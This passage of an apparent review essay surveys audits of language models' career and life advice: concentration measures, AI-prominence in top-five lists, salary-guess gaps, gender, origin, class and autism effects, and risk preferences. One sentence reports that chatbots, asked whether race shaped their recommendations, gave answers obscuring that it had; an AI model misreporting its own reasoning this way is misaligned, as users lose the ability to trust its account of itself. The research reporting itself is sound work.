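Pooling the answers given to different people can also mislead. Imagine that half of all nurses have a right to return to their old job. One model tells those nurses to leave and the rest to stay, while another picks "leave" or "stay" at random, with equal odds, each time a nurse asks. The pooled answers have 1 bit of entropy for both models. But if each nurse asks ten times, she gets the same answer every time from the first model and a mixture from the second. Subtracting the average entropy for a single nurse from the pooled entropy measures how much the advice depends on who is asking. The result is 1 bit for the first model and 0 for the second.

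### How the format of the question changes the result

Auditors often make a model choose from fixed options because the answers are easy to count. Real users rarely ask that way, and the results can be very different. Pradhan and colleagues put 50 public-policy questions to six models, first forcing each model to pick a side and later describing a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking it through. When forced to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4%. When helping the user, both reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. A forced-choice audit would therefore have shown a large difference between the two models that this user would not have seen. Models were more neutral on policy than on any other subject in the study, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller for careers.

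There is also no simple correction for the format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a sycophancy test and found that scores differed by about 20 percentage points on average, but by 3 for one model and 33 for another. According to the short review in *GYROval* (2026), earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether forced choices strengthen or weaken the leanings they are meant to reveal.

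Asking for a "top five" causes a different distortion. A model that writes a list can avoid repeating its earlier suggestions, and Geng and colleagues found that asking for a list often produced more variety than the other existing methods they tried. But a model is more likely to choose some options on its list than others. In their own method, a model lists options and a random number generator chooses among them. When Claude Opus 4.8 made the choice instead, variety on open-ended chat questions fell from about 10.6 effective answers to 5.3, because the model kept choosing from the middle of its list.

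The nurses' example shows how much this could matter. If the model were asked for its top three suggestions, they would presumably be the clinic, teaching and administration every time. Counting each mention equally would give 3.0 effective options instead of 2.2, and an average popularity of 0.30, the same as the population's. The data would no longer show a pull toward the usual path, even though the model hadn't changed. Lists can also remove variety, since a path that comes up once in fifty single answers might never make the top three. An auditor who uses lists should at least report the first suggestion separately and also test the open question that a user would actually ask.

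### An audit of 41 occupations

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, applied measures of concentration to the way models portray workers. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to generate a profile of someone in each of 41 US occupations, including the person's gender, ethnicity, salary and biography. Each model did this 10,000 times per occupation (1,000 for DeepSeek), in a fresh conversation every time and at the default temperature. The baseline was the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2023 on who does each job.

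The researchers computed entropy and the share of profiles in the most common category. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% the same gender, and Gemini 89%. Gender entropy averaged between 0.15 and 0.45 bits depending on the model, compared with 0.66 in the real workforce. For race, three of the models averaged between 0.62 and 0.83 bits, compared with 1.31 in the real workforce. Gemini almost matched the workforce on race overall, but made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

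The portrayals were narrow, but they weren't always typical. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the gender the model portrayed most often was the minority in the real workforce. Women are 23% of American chefs, yet all four models made most chefs women, and in the most extreme case all of them. A model that makes every chef a woman has an entropy of zero and an average popularity of 0.23, compared with 0.65 for a model that matches the workforce. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. White workers are the majority in most of these occupations, but their share of the profiles was on average about 31 percentage points lower than their share of the workforce. The researchers suspect that efforts to make models less biased have overcorrected in some cases.

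This audit tests how models describe workers, not how they advise people. A model that portrays every electrician as a man might still recommend the trade to a woman who asked about it, and none of these prompts included a person asking for advice. Each prompt also requested only one worker, so describing the most likely one would not be odd in any single answer, even if the model always did so. The researchers used a single wording and note that other wordings could shift the results. They also stress that the labour statistics describe the workforce as it is, including the effects of past discrimination, and are not a standard for fair portrayal.

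### How much variety is right

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that the right kind and amount of variety depend on the task. They distinguish eight types of task. A question with one correct answer should get the same answer every time. A maths problem should get the same solution, but the method may vary. Stories should differ in plot or setting, and requests for advice or opinions should produce different views. Comparing a model's entropy with the workforce's can instead suggest that advice should be as varied as people's lives.

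To check that these distinctions match what people notice, they had 22 people label 105 pairs of answers as the same or meaningfully different. Half of the participants saw the definition for the type of task and half used their own judgment, and the two groups largely agreed. Verdicts from automated judges given the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the unguided participants, compared with 0.78 for a general measure of similarity in meaning and 0.63 for one based on shared vocabulary. Only 15 of the pairs were advice or opinions, so there is little evidence about advice in particular. The results still support counting different recommendations rather than different wordings, since two answers to the nurse can share hardly any words and both contain the recommendation to stay.

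Indiscriminate variety can introduce wrong answers. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or told models simply to give diverse answers, the models gave about two different answers to questions that had only one correct answer.

A conversation about a career mixes several of these tasks. If the nurse asks whether the hospital must hold her post during unpaid leave, there is one right answer. If she asks what else people with her training do, a wide range of suggestions is useful. If she describes her savings, her mortgage and her right to return, and asks whether to go, Jain and colleagues' scheme would call for different views. Those views need to appear in the same answer to help her. A model that tells her to go on Monday and to stay on Tuesday, on the same facts, is inconsistent, and she may see only one of the two answers. Across many nurses, the verdicts should vary with their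 circumstances.

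## Which courses and careers models recommend

The simplest way to audit career advice is to ask a model for the best courses or careers without describing the person asking. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Benaya Trabelsi, Jonathan Shaki and Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University asked a range of models 100 such questions and counted how often the answer was artificial intelligence.

### Top-five lists

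The questions covered what to study, what career to choose, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. Each domain had five questions, each worded five ways. A typical question was "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" The career questions covered industries, job roles, career paths, professions and types of jobs. The models had to return exactly five items, strongest first, without explanation. An item counted as AI only if it contained an explicit term such as "AI", "machine learning" or "prompt engineering", so "data scientist" and "software engineer" didn't count.

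The first version of the study, in January 2026, tested 17 models. The proprietary ones included AI in 99% of their lists of what to study and 84% of their lists of industries to work in. A later version tested 11 newer models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and seven open models that anyone can download.

| Domain | Lists that include AI | Average position of AI when included |
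| --- | --- | --- |
| Startups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investment | 41% | 1.32 |

An average position of 1.07 means that AI was nearly always ranked first. Each list that ranks it lower adds at least one place to the total, so AI missed first place on at most about 7% of the study lists that included it, and came first on at least 91% of all study lists. A student who followed a model's first suggestion would nearly always study AI, whichever model they used.

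The career lists were less uniform. AI was missing from 106 of the 275, and when it appeared it often wasn't listed first. The 61% of lists that included AI is a rough estimate (95% confidence interval 46% to 76%) because it rests on five basic questions and 11 models. Across all four domains, the share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% for IBM's Granite 4.1 to 86% for Google's Gemma 4.

The researchers recorded only whether AI was on the list and where it ranked. The other four places could have gone to dozens of different fields or to the same four every time, so we can't calculate the entropy of the recommendations from these results.

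The study also ran every model at a temperature of zero, with reasoning off or kept to a minimum and no web access. Results at temperature zero don't show how much more likely a model is to recommend AI than its next choice, so someone who asks ChatGPT or Gemini the same question in the ordinary app might see more variety than the table suggests. The study can't show how much more.

Every question asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment. The researchers cite another paper, still under review, which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. They therefore call the result "prominence" rather than bias, since nobody knows how often AI *should* appear on such a list.

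Models may give much more varied advice to someone who asks for help with a decision than they do when ranking options for a stranger. In an informal test for Education Next's *Hey, Claude, Should I Go To College?*, several chatbots responded to the question of whether to go to college by suggesting things for the student to consider. ChatGPT's suggestions included what kind of work the student wanted, whether they enjoyed academic learning and what they could afford. It also listed alternatives such as apprenticeships, trade schools and military service. This answer was neither narrow nor fashionable, but it didn't recommend anything.

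### What models think AI jobs pay

The researchers also asked whether models overrate AI, using US government records as a benchmark. An employer who wants to hire a foreign professional on an H-1B visa must file a form listing the job's title, occupation, location and *prevailing wage*, which is roughly the going rate for that occupation in that area.

Qwen3.6-27B, one of the open models, sorted the job titles on these forms into AI and non-AI. A human expert checked 200 of its labels and agreed with 190. The researchers then matched each AI job with a non-AI job from the same year, occupation code, state, industry and wage level. A pair might be a machine learning engineer and an ordinary software developer whose employers filed both jobs under the same occupation. This left 1,002 jobs of each kind.

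The models guessed each job's annual salary from its title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions. Their guesses were on average 11.0% above the prevailing wage for AI jobs and 3.5% above it for other jobs, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. At a prevailing wage of $120,000, that means guesses of about $133,000 for an AI job and $124,000 for another job. The gap was in the same direction for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the January version, the gap for proprietary models was about 10 points.

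Matched jobs can still differ in ways the matching misses, so the researchers tested the effect of the title alone by swapping the titles in 495 of the pairs and changing nothing else. The AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. The prevailing wages of the AI jobs in these pairs were 2.7% higher than those of their partners, so the models added about 7% more for the title than the wage records support.

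I think this shows convincingly that models raise their salary guesses when a job title contains "AI". It is much weaker evidence that they raise them too much, because the prevailing wage is only the legal minimum for an H-1B worker, and employers may pay far more. The government's figures for it depend on the occupation, area and level of the job, not on whether the title mentions AI, so two jobs matched on nearly all of those things will have similar prevailing wages even if one pays twice as much as the other. If companies pay people with AI titles well above the minimum, the models could be right about salaries and still look biased. A better test would compare the guesses with the wage the employer offered, which is also on the forms.

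The results also have smaller limits. H-1B jobs are mostly for graduates and many are in technology, so the results don't show whether models exaggerate the pay of AI jobs relative to nursing or carpentry. And at a temperature of zero, each guess is the model's single most likely answer, which may differ from the average of its answers over many tries.

The third experiment avoids the problem with wages. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates particular US college programmes awarded in a year, given the previous year's number and a description of the college. The researchers checked the estimates against official counts, both for AI programmes and for similar programmes in other computing subjects, such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models overestimated the number of awards by 28% more for AI programmes than for the others (confidence interval 13% to 46%).

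Tiny new programmes can affect that number a lot, because 209 of the 608 counts were zero and the researchers added one to every estimate and every count so they could compute a ratio. An estimate of three graduates for a programme that had none then counts as four times too high, while an estimate of 23 for a programme that had 20 counts as only 14% too high. When the researchers kept only programmes with a record from the year before, the difference fell to 15%. Still, the direction held for all 11 models, which appear to overestimate how many people graduate from AI programmes.

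### Is AI simply a good choice?

One defence of the models is that AI is a good thing to study because it pays well, and that the models have no information about the person asking. An adviser in that position can do no better than recommend what suits people best on average, which is the same for everyone. By that argument, putting AI first on 91% of the study lists is no more a mistake than a doctor giving every anonymous caller the same advice about sleep.

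The argument is sound, but it justifies less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 students who ask, 30 would do best in AI and the other 70 would do best in one of seven other fields, ten in each. AI is then the right first suggestion for a student the model knows nothing about, because any other field would be right for only ten students, but it is still wrong for 70. If the model always lists the same four other fields after AI, 30 students will never see their best field on the list.

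Random variety wouldn't fix this. If the model picked the other four fields at random from the seven, an average of 70 students would still find theirs, though the other 30 would no longer always come from the same three fields. The model can do better only by finding out something about the student. Any fault therefore lies more in ranking fields without asking the student questions than in naming AI.

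The defence also assumes that AI is the best field on average, which is hard to know. Most people who work in AI chose it, and presumably many of them were good at mathematics and liked programming, so their salaries are a poor guide to what a student picked at random would earn. The question was also about the best field "right now", but a student who starts a degree now will enter the job market several years later, possibly alongside many others who got the same advice. The salary and degree experiments don't settle this either, because they compare AI with closely related fields in computing and technology, not with alternatives such as physiotherapy.

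### What is common in text and what is common in life

Few people study AI or work in it, so it isn't a typical choice, whether or not it is a good one. The most common jobs in the United States include home care, shop work and serving fast food, and the most common subjects for a first degree are business and health. A model that recommends AI to nearly every student gives advice that is low in both entropy and average popularity, like the model in the earlier example that recommended the rarest path to most nurses.

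This fits poorly with the popular idea that language models give average advice because they have learned from an average of everything. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on business strategy, makes a careful version of that argument, attributing both the strengths and the weaknesses of these models to their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data. That may well be true, but, as noted earlier, how often something appears in text may not reflect how common it is in life. Millions of people look after the elderly, but few of them write articles about it, whereas AI employs far fewer people and gets an enormous amount of coverage.

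Even when nobody asks for the "best" of anything, models can give people occupations in proportions far from those in real life. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the occupations that four older models gave to invented people. GPT-4o mini made 54% of the men teachers and 24% software engineers. It made 44% of the women environmental scientists, a job held by well under 1% of working women. Among the women invented by Cohere's Command R+, 18% were chief executives and 10% were prima ballerinas. These shares are as lopsided as those in the audit of 41 occupations described earlier, and some of the favourites are extremely rare jobs, more typical of stories and brochures than of actual workforces.

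Frequency in text can't be the whole explanation, because the answer also depends on what the model is asked to do. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compared asking models to name a consumer brand with asking them to recommend one. Asking for a recommendation shifted the odds away from the brand the model would otherwise name and toward a different one. This happened in every base model tested, before any training as an assistant. So models seem to learn from text what people recommend separately from what people mention. If careers work the same way, a model might name "teacher" when asked for an occupation and "AI engineer" when asked for a good one. Nobody seems to have run that comparison for careers, though it would be easy to do.

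*CCD-Bench* (2025), a study of advice across cultures, found a similar pattern. In it, 17 models chose between answers to a dilemma, each reflecting the values of a different group of countries. The median model picked the Nordic answer about twice as often as chance, and the models leaned in the same directions, though some more strongly than others. The Nordic countries have about 0.3% of the world's population, and I doubt they wrote most of the training data. *CCD-Bench* describes the Nordic-style answers as highly egalitarian and consensus-driven, qualities that sound good. A model that favored whatever sounds good would produce both this result and lists with AI at the top.

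On this reading, "typical" can mean at least three things, namely what people mostly do, what they mostly write about, and what they mostly recommend in writing. The recommendations for AI are typical only in the last two senses. A model that follows what people do would advise someone like the nurse to stay on the ward, while one that follows what people recommend might advise her to retrain in health informatics.

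### Fashionable advice in management

If models lean toward what writers praise, that should show up in other kinds of advice too. The clearest test so far is a business strategy study that Romasanta, Thomas and Levina published in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They call their finding "trendslop". Esade Business School in Barcelona led the study, which Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*.

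The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, descriptions of a company choosing between two strategies, such as whether to put long-term or short-term growth first, or whether to use technology to replace its workers or to help them do more. Over 15,000 simulations, the models' recommendations usually clustered on the same side, although the researchers expected them to vary if the models were responding to each company's situation. The recommendations often still clustered after the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons first.

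The models tended to prefer the side with the better reputation. "Augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated, and the researchers think the models picked up these associations from their training text. This fits the results on AI, where the models also agree on an option that is popular among people who write about the subject.

The study can't show that the advice is atypical without knowing how real companies decide when they face the same choices and what human consultants tell them. The researchers compare the models to a junior consultant or a recent MBA graduate, so human advice may be just as fashionable. Long-term growth may also usually be the better goal, in which case some of the agreement is good judgment. The forced choice between two options may also have distorted the models' leanings. ChatGPT sometimes declined to choose and recommended both.

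The most worrying finding for career advice is that detailed descriptions of the company reduced the models' leanings only modestly, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, a University of Duisburg-Essen summary of the study. If models treat people as they seem to treat companies, telling a model about the violins, the savings and the right to return would change its tone more than its recommendation. But choosing a career is quite different from resolving a company's strategic dilemma, so this would need to be tested directly.

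### What the career benchmark measures

One benchmark, CareerNet, tests career guidance directly. It uses questions from CareerVillage, a website where volunteers answer questions about work. The Learning Agency's *CareerNet Technical Overview* (2025) says the site has over 60,000 questions and the benchmark is meant to support lower-income people in particular. CareerNet covers computer science, allied health (jobs such as radiographer or physiotherapist) and retraining for a new field.

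Renaissance Philanthropy's *Can AI Give Reliable Career Advice?* describes the project's first test, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick answered 300 questions. An automated system scored each answer for completeness (whether it covered the relevant information) and coherence (whether it was well organised and easy to follow). GPT-5.2 and Gemini gave "fully complete" answers about 77% of the time, and Llama's answers were the most coherent. Renaissance Philanthropy compared the overall result to a C grade.

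Renaissance Philanthropy's *Expanding the CareerNet Benchmark* later added Claude Fable, which came first on both measures. It gave fully complete answers to 84% of the questions, against 74–79% for the other three models. The volunteers' answers were less complete than those of any model, but more coherent than GPT-5.2's. The volunteers were writing in their free time and had no reason to cover everything, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would compare with a professional adviser who has an hour to spend.

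CareerNet doesn't measure whether the advice is narrow or typical, because neither score depends on which careers the model recommends. A model that steered everyone toward cybersecurity in clear and thorough prose could score very well. The first report calls coherence "correctness" but defines it as being well written, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the facts are right. Many of the questions may not involve a choice between careers. The benchmark's labels distinguish between people who want to know about educational requirements, job responsibilities and career progression, which are things people ask about a career they already have in mind.

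The good scores on CareerNet are compatible with the lopsided lists because a model can explain well how to become a radiographer and still suggest the same few careers to everyone who has no idea what to do. A developer who trained a model only to improve its CareerNet score would have no incentive to make those suggestions more varied.

### Audits with realistic users

Very few audits test what a model recommends once it knows a lot about a person, which is what matters most to someone with an unusual plan. Most of the evidence comes from single questions, and the studies that use detailed profiles usually measure something else.

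*DrawOffer* (2026) has some of the most realistic users. It tests software that supports people through their careers, using 102 fictional people at stages from intern to senior employee. The software talks to them over time, and at 580 checkpoints the test compares its record of a person's abilities, experience and problems with what the record should contain. This comparison is useful because a model can't take into account details it has forgotten. But the test doesn't measure how varied the software's advice is. All 102 people work, or want to work, in one of five areas of the technology industry, one of which is AI. The development team wrote both the characters and the expected results, so there is no independent check on either.

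*Where Should I Study?* records which universities and programmes models recommend to people with different profiles, but it tested only three small open models, and the profiles consist of a few demographic facts. Its findings concern differences between groups of users. The paper also outlines how to adapt its measure of diversity to jobs, by counting how many of a city's employers a model's recommendations reach. Such an audit would show whether a model recommends the same few large technology companies to everyone in Leeds or Ohio.

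A review of AI in career guidance for young people drew on existing research, consulted 22 organisations and concluded that better evidence is needed, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Report calls for better evidence on the use of AI*. The foundation has since funded the University of Warwick's Institute for Employment Research to develop and try out a way of comparing careers advice from AI and human advisers, according to FE News' *Why We Need Better Evidence*. Every study in this section lacks a human baseline, and the comparison will supply one if it records which careers the AI and the human advisers recommend, and to whom.

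## How advice changes with the user's sex, origin or income

To find out whether a model treats people differently because of who they are, researchers send it two versions of the same question that differ in one fact about the person asking. They have to send each version many times. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) traces this paired test to civil-rights-era studies of discrimination in hiring and housing. If the nurse asks about violin-making as a woman and then, in a new conversation, as a man with the same savings and mortgage, only sex can explain a consistent difference in the answers.

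The paired test can reveal a pull toward the usual path that measures of variety miss. If a model tells every woman to study nursing and every man to study engineering, and equal numbers of each ask, the pooled answers are evenly split, yet every student is told to study what is typical for their sex. All the variety comes from differences between the groups, as it did with the model that advised nurses to leave only if they had a right to return. That advice was sensible, so a difference between groups shows that the advice depends on who is asking, but not whether it should.

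### When a difference is a fault

A useful test of whether advice should depend on a user's sex, origin or income is whether that fact still helps predict how a choice would turn out once the adviser knows the user's interests and abilities. If the adviser has seen a student's maths marks and knows that she rebuilds motorbikes, her sex adds very little to a prediction of whether she would enjoy engineering. Her income still affects which courses she can afford, however good her marks are.

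Group membership can carry some information when the adviser knows almost nothing else, and the shrinkage formula limits how large a difference in advice it could justify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average fit for engineering is 55 among the men who ask and 45 among the women, with the same variances as in the nurse's example. The estimates for a man and a woman with identical evidence would then differ by (1 − *w*) × 10 points, which is 7.5 points after one piece of evidence, 2.5 after nine and 1 after 27. If the gap in a model's advice stays the same however much the student says about herself, the formula doesn't justify it. An audit could check this by adding the same interests and marks to both versions of the question, but very few do.

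Even the 7.5 points are doubtful. Nobody observes average fit directly, and a model that inferred it from who studies engineering today would be treating the effects of past advice as evidence of fit. The adviser could also ask about her marks. Geiger and colleagues use a stricter standard for sex, counting any difference in a salary recommendation against the model. They don't apply it to a person's university or degree subject, which employers may usually take into account.

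Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots made racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their race or only hinted at it. When users asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots' answers obscured that it had, so users can't find out by asking the model.

### Fields of study

An Italian student who asks for advice often reveals their sex without meaning to, because words such as "student" and "undecided" have masculine and feminine forms. *Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare answers to pairs of questions that differed by a few letters. The prompts described an undecided student, gave no interests or marks, and asked for five degree courses. The study tested 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with 639 prompts, repeated at three temperatures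 for 6,570 requests.

In one pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering and economics to both students. The rest of the man's list was medicine, communication and biotechnology, and the rest of the woman's was nursing, language mediation and psychology.

The researchers scored each list from 0 to 15 for its science and technology content, giving 5 points for a science or technology degree in first place, 4 for one in second, and so on. They then calculated how far, on average, the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other. The distance between the feminine and masculine forms was 1.20 points. It grew to 1.73 when the prompts also included a typical male or female first name. Grammar alone produced 61% to 76% of the difference seen with names, depending on the measure.

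The 1.20 greatly overstates the pull on people typing their own question, because it combines three kinds of prompt. When the prompt said "you are a student", which asks the model to play the part, the distance was 2.62. When the student wrote in the first person, as a real user would, it was only 0.50, and when a parent asked about a son or daughter, it was 0.57. Swapping a science degree with the non-science degree below it in half of the women's lists would produce a distance of half a point.

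Prompts with masculine forms also got a narrower range of subjects, close to what the models recommended when the prompt didn't describe a student. The advice for women was more varied but further from science. The study didn't compare the models with human counsellors, and the Swiss adults described earlier also advised sons and daughters differently.

The newest models in this study came from the same generation as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. Later models may not have solved the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the much older GPT-3.5 was among the least biased on one measure.

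### Jobs by country of origin

*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) varied country and sex together. In the prompts, the user asks for job suggestions for a friend who has lost a job abroad and must go home unless they find another. The researchers used 25 countries of origin and four pronoun options for the friend, and asked in English, Spanish and German. They sent 300,000 prompts to five small open models from the Llama family and sorted the suggested jobs into 22 categories.

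Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Basque text, often suggested project management or computing for Canadian men, and care work or cleaning for Canadian women. Latxa and Llama 3 often suggested low-status jobs for women from Costa Rica and Morocco.

The researchers also found biases against particular combinations of sex and country in models that looked fair by sex alone and by country alone. Suppose a model suggests cleaning jobs to 70% of Colombian women and 30% of Colombian men, but to 30% of Canadian women and 70% of Canadian men. Men and women would get the suggestion equally often overall, as would Colombians and Canadians, but Colombian women would get it more than twice as often as Colombian men.

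However, Latxa and Llama 3 are base models, which few people would ask for career advice. The two models trained to follow instructions were the least biased in the study, and one of them, Llama 3 Instruct, kept about the same ratio of pronouns in every job category. The result closest to real use is therefore fairly reassuring, although it comes from a small model released in 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the large assistants people use now.

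The study counted any departure from an even split as bias. The researchers acknowledge that this may be the wrong standard, and that the best response might be to ask about the friend's qualifications first. Some differences would certainly be justified. Canadians in certain professions, including accountancy, can work in the United States under a visa that Colombians can't get, however skilled they are. That could be a reason to mention the visa to a Canadian accountant, but not to suggest cleaning jobs to a Colombian one.

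### Universities by class, nationality and sex

*Where Should I Study?* tested language models with 360 invented students, one for every combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. Each student asked for three master's programmes "where I have a good chance of acceptance". The researchers scored each recommended university by its QS world ranking, from 1 for the top university to 0 for anything below 1,200th. Mistral's recommendations averaged 0.96 for students with a "high-class" financial background and 0.57 for those with a "low-class" one, equivalent to ranks of about 44 and 513. The drop was smaller for Llama, from 0.90 to 0.79, and for Gemma, from 0.65 to 0.55.

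Money affects where someone can study, so some difference is reasonable. But these students asked where they could get in, and a highly ranked university can be cheap or offer a scholarship. The study didn't measure fees, so it can't show whether the difference reflects an attempt to save poorer students money or an assumption that they were weaker candidates.

The results on nationality suggest that the models have the opposite fault and ignore a fact that matters. The students came from 40 countries, but between 52% and 80% of the recommendations, depending on the model, were for universities in the United States and Britain. When asked the basic question, Gemma and Mistral recommended none of the Indian universities in the ranking.

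When it tested the effect of sex, the study stated the student's abilities, which most audits leave out. One version of the prompt gave the student an engineering background, a distinction and excellent internships. Men got mostly engineering programmes, but women and transgender students still got many suggestions in social policy. Gender is no reason to think that an engineer with the same degree and record would prefer social policy, so this is stereotyping by the test above. It is also the most worrying result for anyone hoping to get better advice by giving more detail. But it comes from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and nobody appears to have retested it on a leading assistant.

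### What salary to ask for

In June 2024, Geiger and colleagues sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT, asking what starting salary a recent graduate should request at Google. When the prompt was written as if by the graduate, the recommended salary was about $1,000 (roughly 1%) higher for he/him pronouns than for she/her. When it was written as if by an employer, calling the graduate "he" or "she" made no significant difference.

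Other details changed the recommendation more than the user's sex did. A degree from Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, raised it by an average of about $1,400 compared with naming no university. A history degree lowered it by about $12,600 compared with naming no subject. A 1% gap between men and women is still unfair, but these models' erratic answers were a bigger reason not to rely on them.

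*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) asked four mostly small models what salary to request for junior and senior posts in Denver. It compared people who differed only in sex, ethnicity or migrant status, using 30 answers for each. The difference was statistically significant in 111 of the 400 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20. The paper then combined the traits with the highest average recommendations into one profile and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

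Those two people are deliberate extremes, and hardly anyone would describe themselves that way when asking about pay. But the researchers point out that an assistant which remembers earlier conversations may already know all three facts.

In the most recent audit, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, signalling sex only through first names and pronouns. All four models still recommended higher salary targets for men than for women with the same qualifications. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. This doesn't show that models have become more biased since 2024, because the jobs and questions were different. All the names were typical of white Americans, so the study doesn't show how sex and ethnicity together affect the advice.

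The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They gave higher priority to remote work, parental leave and flexible hours for women, and to company shares, relocation assistance and severance pay for men. These differences closely matched the views of 500 American adults about which terms suit a breadwinner and which suit a carer. In an earlier set of 6,000 open-ended queries, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women. The prompts included no information about children or family plans. Parental leave is well worth negotiating for someone about to have a child, but a first name is a poor indicator of that, and a man about to become a father may not hear about it.

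Geiger and colleagues write that women often ask for lower salaries partly because employers sometimes punish them for negotiating hard. If so, a lower target could be accurate advice for a woman even when she is as able as a male candidate. But the adviser would need to explain this, so that she could decide whether to take the risk or present her request differently. Employers' reactions also don't explain the results well, because the gap between men's and women's targets was ten times as large for Claude as for Llama, and both gaps can't accurately reflect how employers react.

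### Autism, disability and other uncommon circumstances

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give different social advice when told that the user is autistic. They collected 345,000 answers from six models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each question asked the model to choose between two actions, such as joining colleagues for drinks or going home to rest, with or without a statement that the user was autistic. They built the questions around 12 stereotypes, and the statement significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

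When users said they were autistic, the advice usually became more restrictive. On average, the models were about 2.4 times as likely to tell them to decline a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of advising this rose from 15.5% to 74.4%. Most models also became more likely to advise staying home rather than going on a date, avoiding a confrontation, or choosing a familiar film over a new one. But saying that one was autistic made little difference to whether the models advised attempting a hard problem at work or handing it to a colleague, so we shouldn't assume without testing that the social caution carries over to career advice.

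The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about whether the cautious advice was bad. One was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Both could be right about themselves. Someone who finds noisy bars exhausting has a good reason to skip the drinks, but many autistic people don't mind the noise. Several participants said they would rather describe their relevant traits than just say they are autistic. Participants tended to prefer the models' free-form answers to the forced choices, so the percentages may exaggerate how restrictive ordinary conversations are. All six models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the audit on newer ones.

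A model can still give a substantive answer when a user reveals an uncommon fact about themselves. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), all 50 mental-health questions got a substantive answer whether or not the user mentioned their identity. The answers referred to the user's identity in 39 of 50 cases for LGBTQIA+ users and 2 of 50 for users who said they were straight.

Research on disability and work has mostly looked at the employer's side. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), models chose candidates without disabilities more often than equally qualified candidates who disclosed a disability. In *ABLEIST* (2025), models wrote conversations about job applicants that often presented a blind applicant's competence as dependent on assistive technology. A model with the same bias might steer a blind accountant away from jobs she could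 do well. Neither study tested career advice for disabled people, and no published audit seems to have done so.

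## Whether the advice is too cautious

Advising an autistic user to skip the drinks and go home is cautious in the everyday sense, since it steers the user away from something that might go badly. Not all tests of caution in language models measure this kind of caution. In some, the model itself chooses between a safe option and a risky one. In others, it advises a person, and still others record whether it gives a verdict at all.

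The same model might pick the safer of two investments, encourage the nurse to spend a year building violins, and decline to say whether she should leave her husband. Someone who saw only its investment choices would wrongly expect it to advise her to keep nursing.

### Choices between gambles

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios and made them choose A or B with a single token. Seven were open models, and the others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Every portfolio had an average yearly return between 2% and 18%. It also had a standard deviation, which measures how far the return typically strays from that average, between 10% and 55%. The researchers then found the value of β that best explained each model's choices in the formula

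value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A model with a β of zero would go by the average return alone, and one with a higher β would give up more return for safety.

All twelve models had a positive β, meaning they were risk averse, but the estimates of β varied nearly fourfold. Suppose a portfolio returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen3 8B, the least risk-averse model, would switch to a portfolio with a standard deviation of 10% only if the new one returned at least 7.4% on average. GPT-4o would switch for about 4%, and Ministral 3, the most risk-averse, would switch even for 2%, the lowest return in the study.

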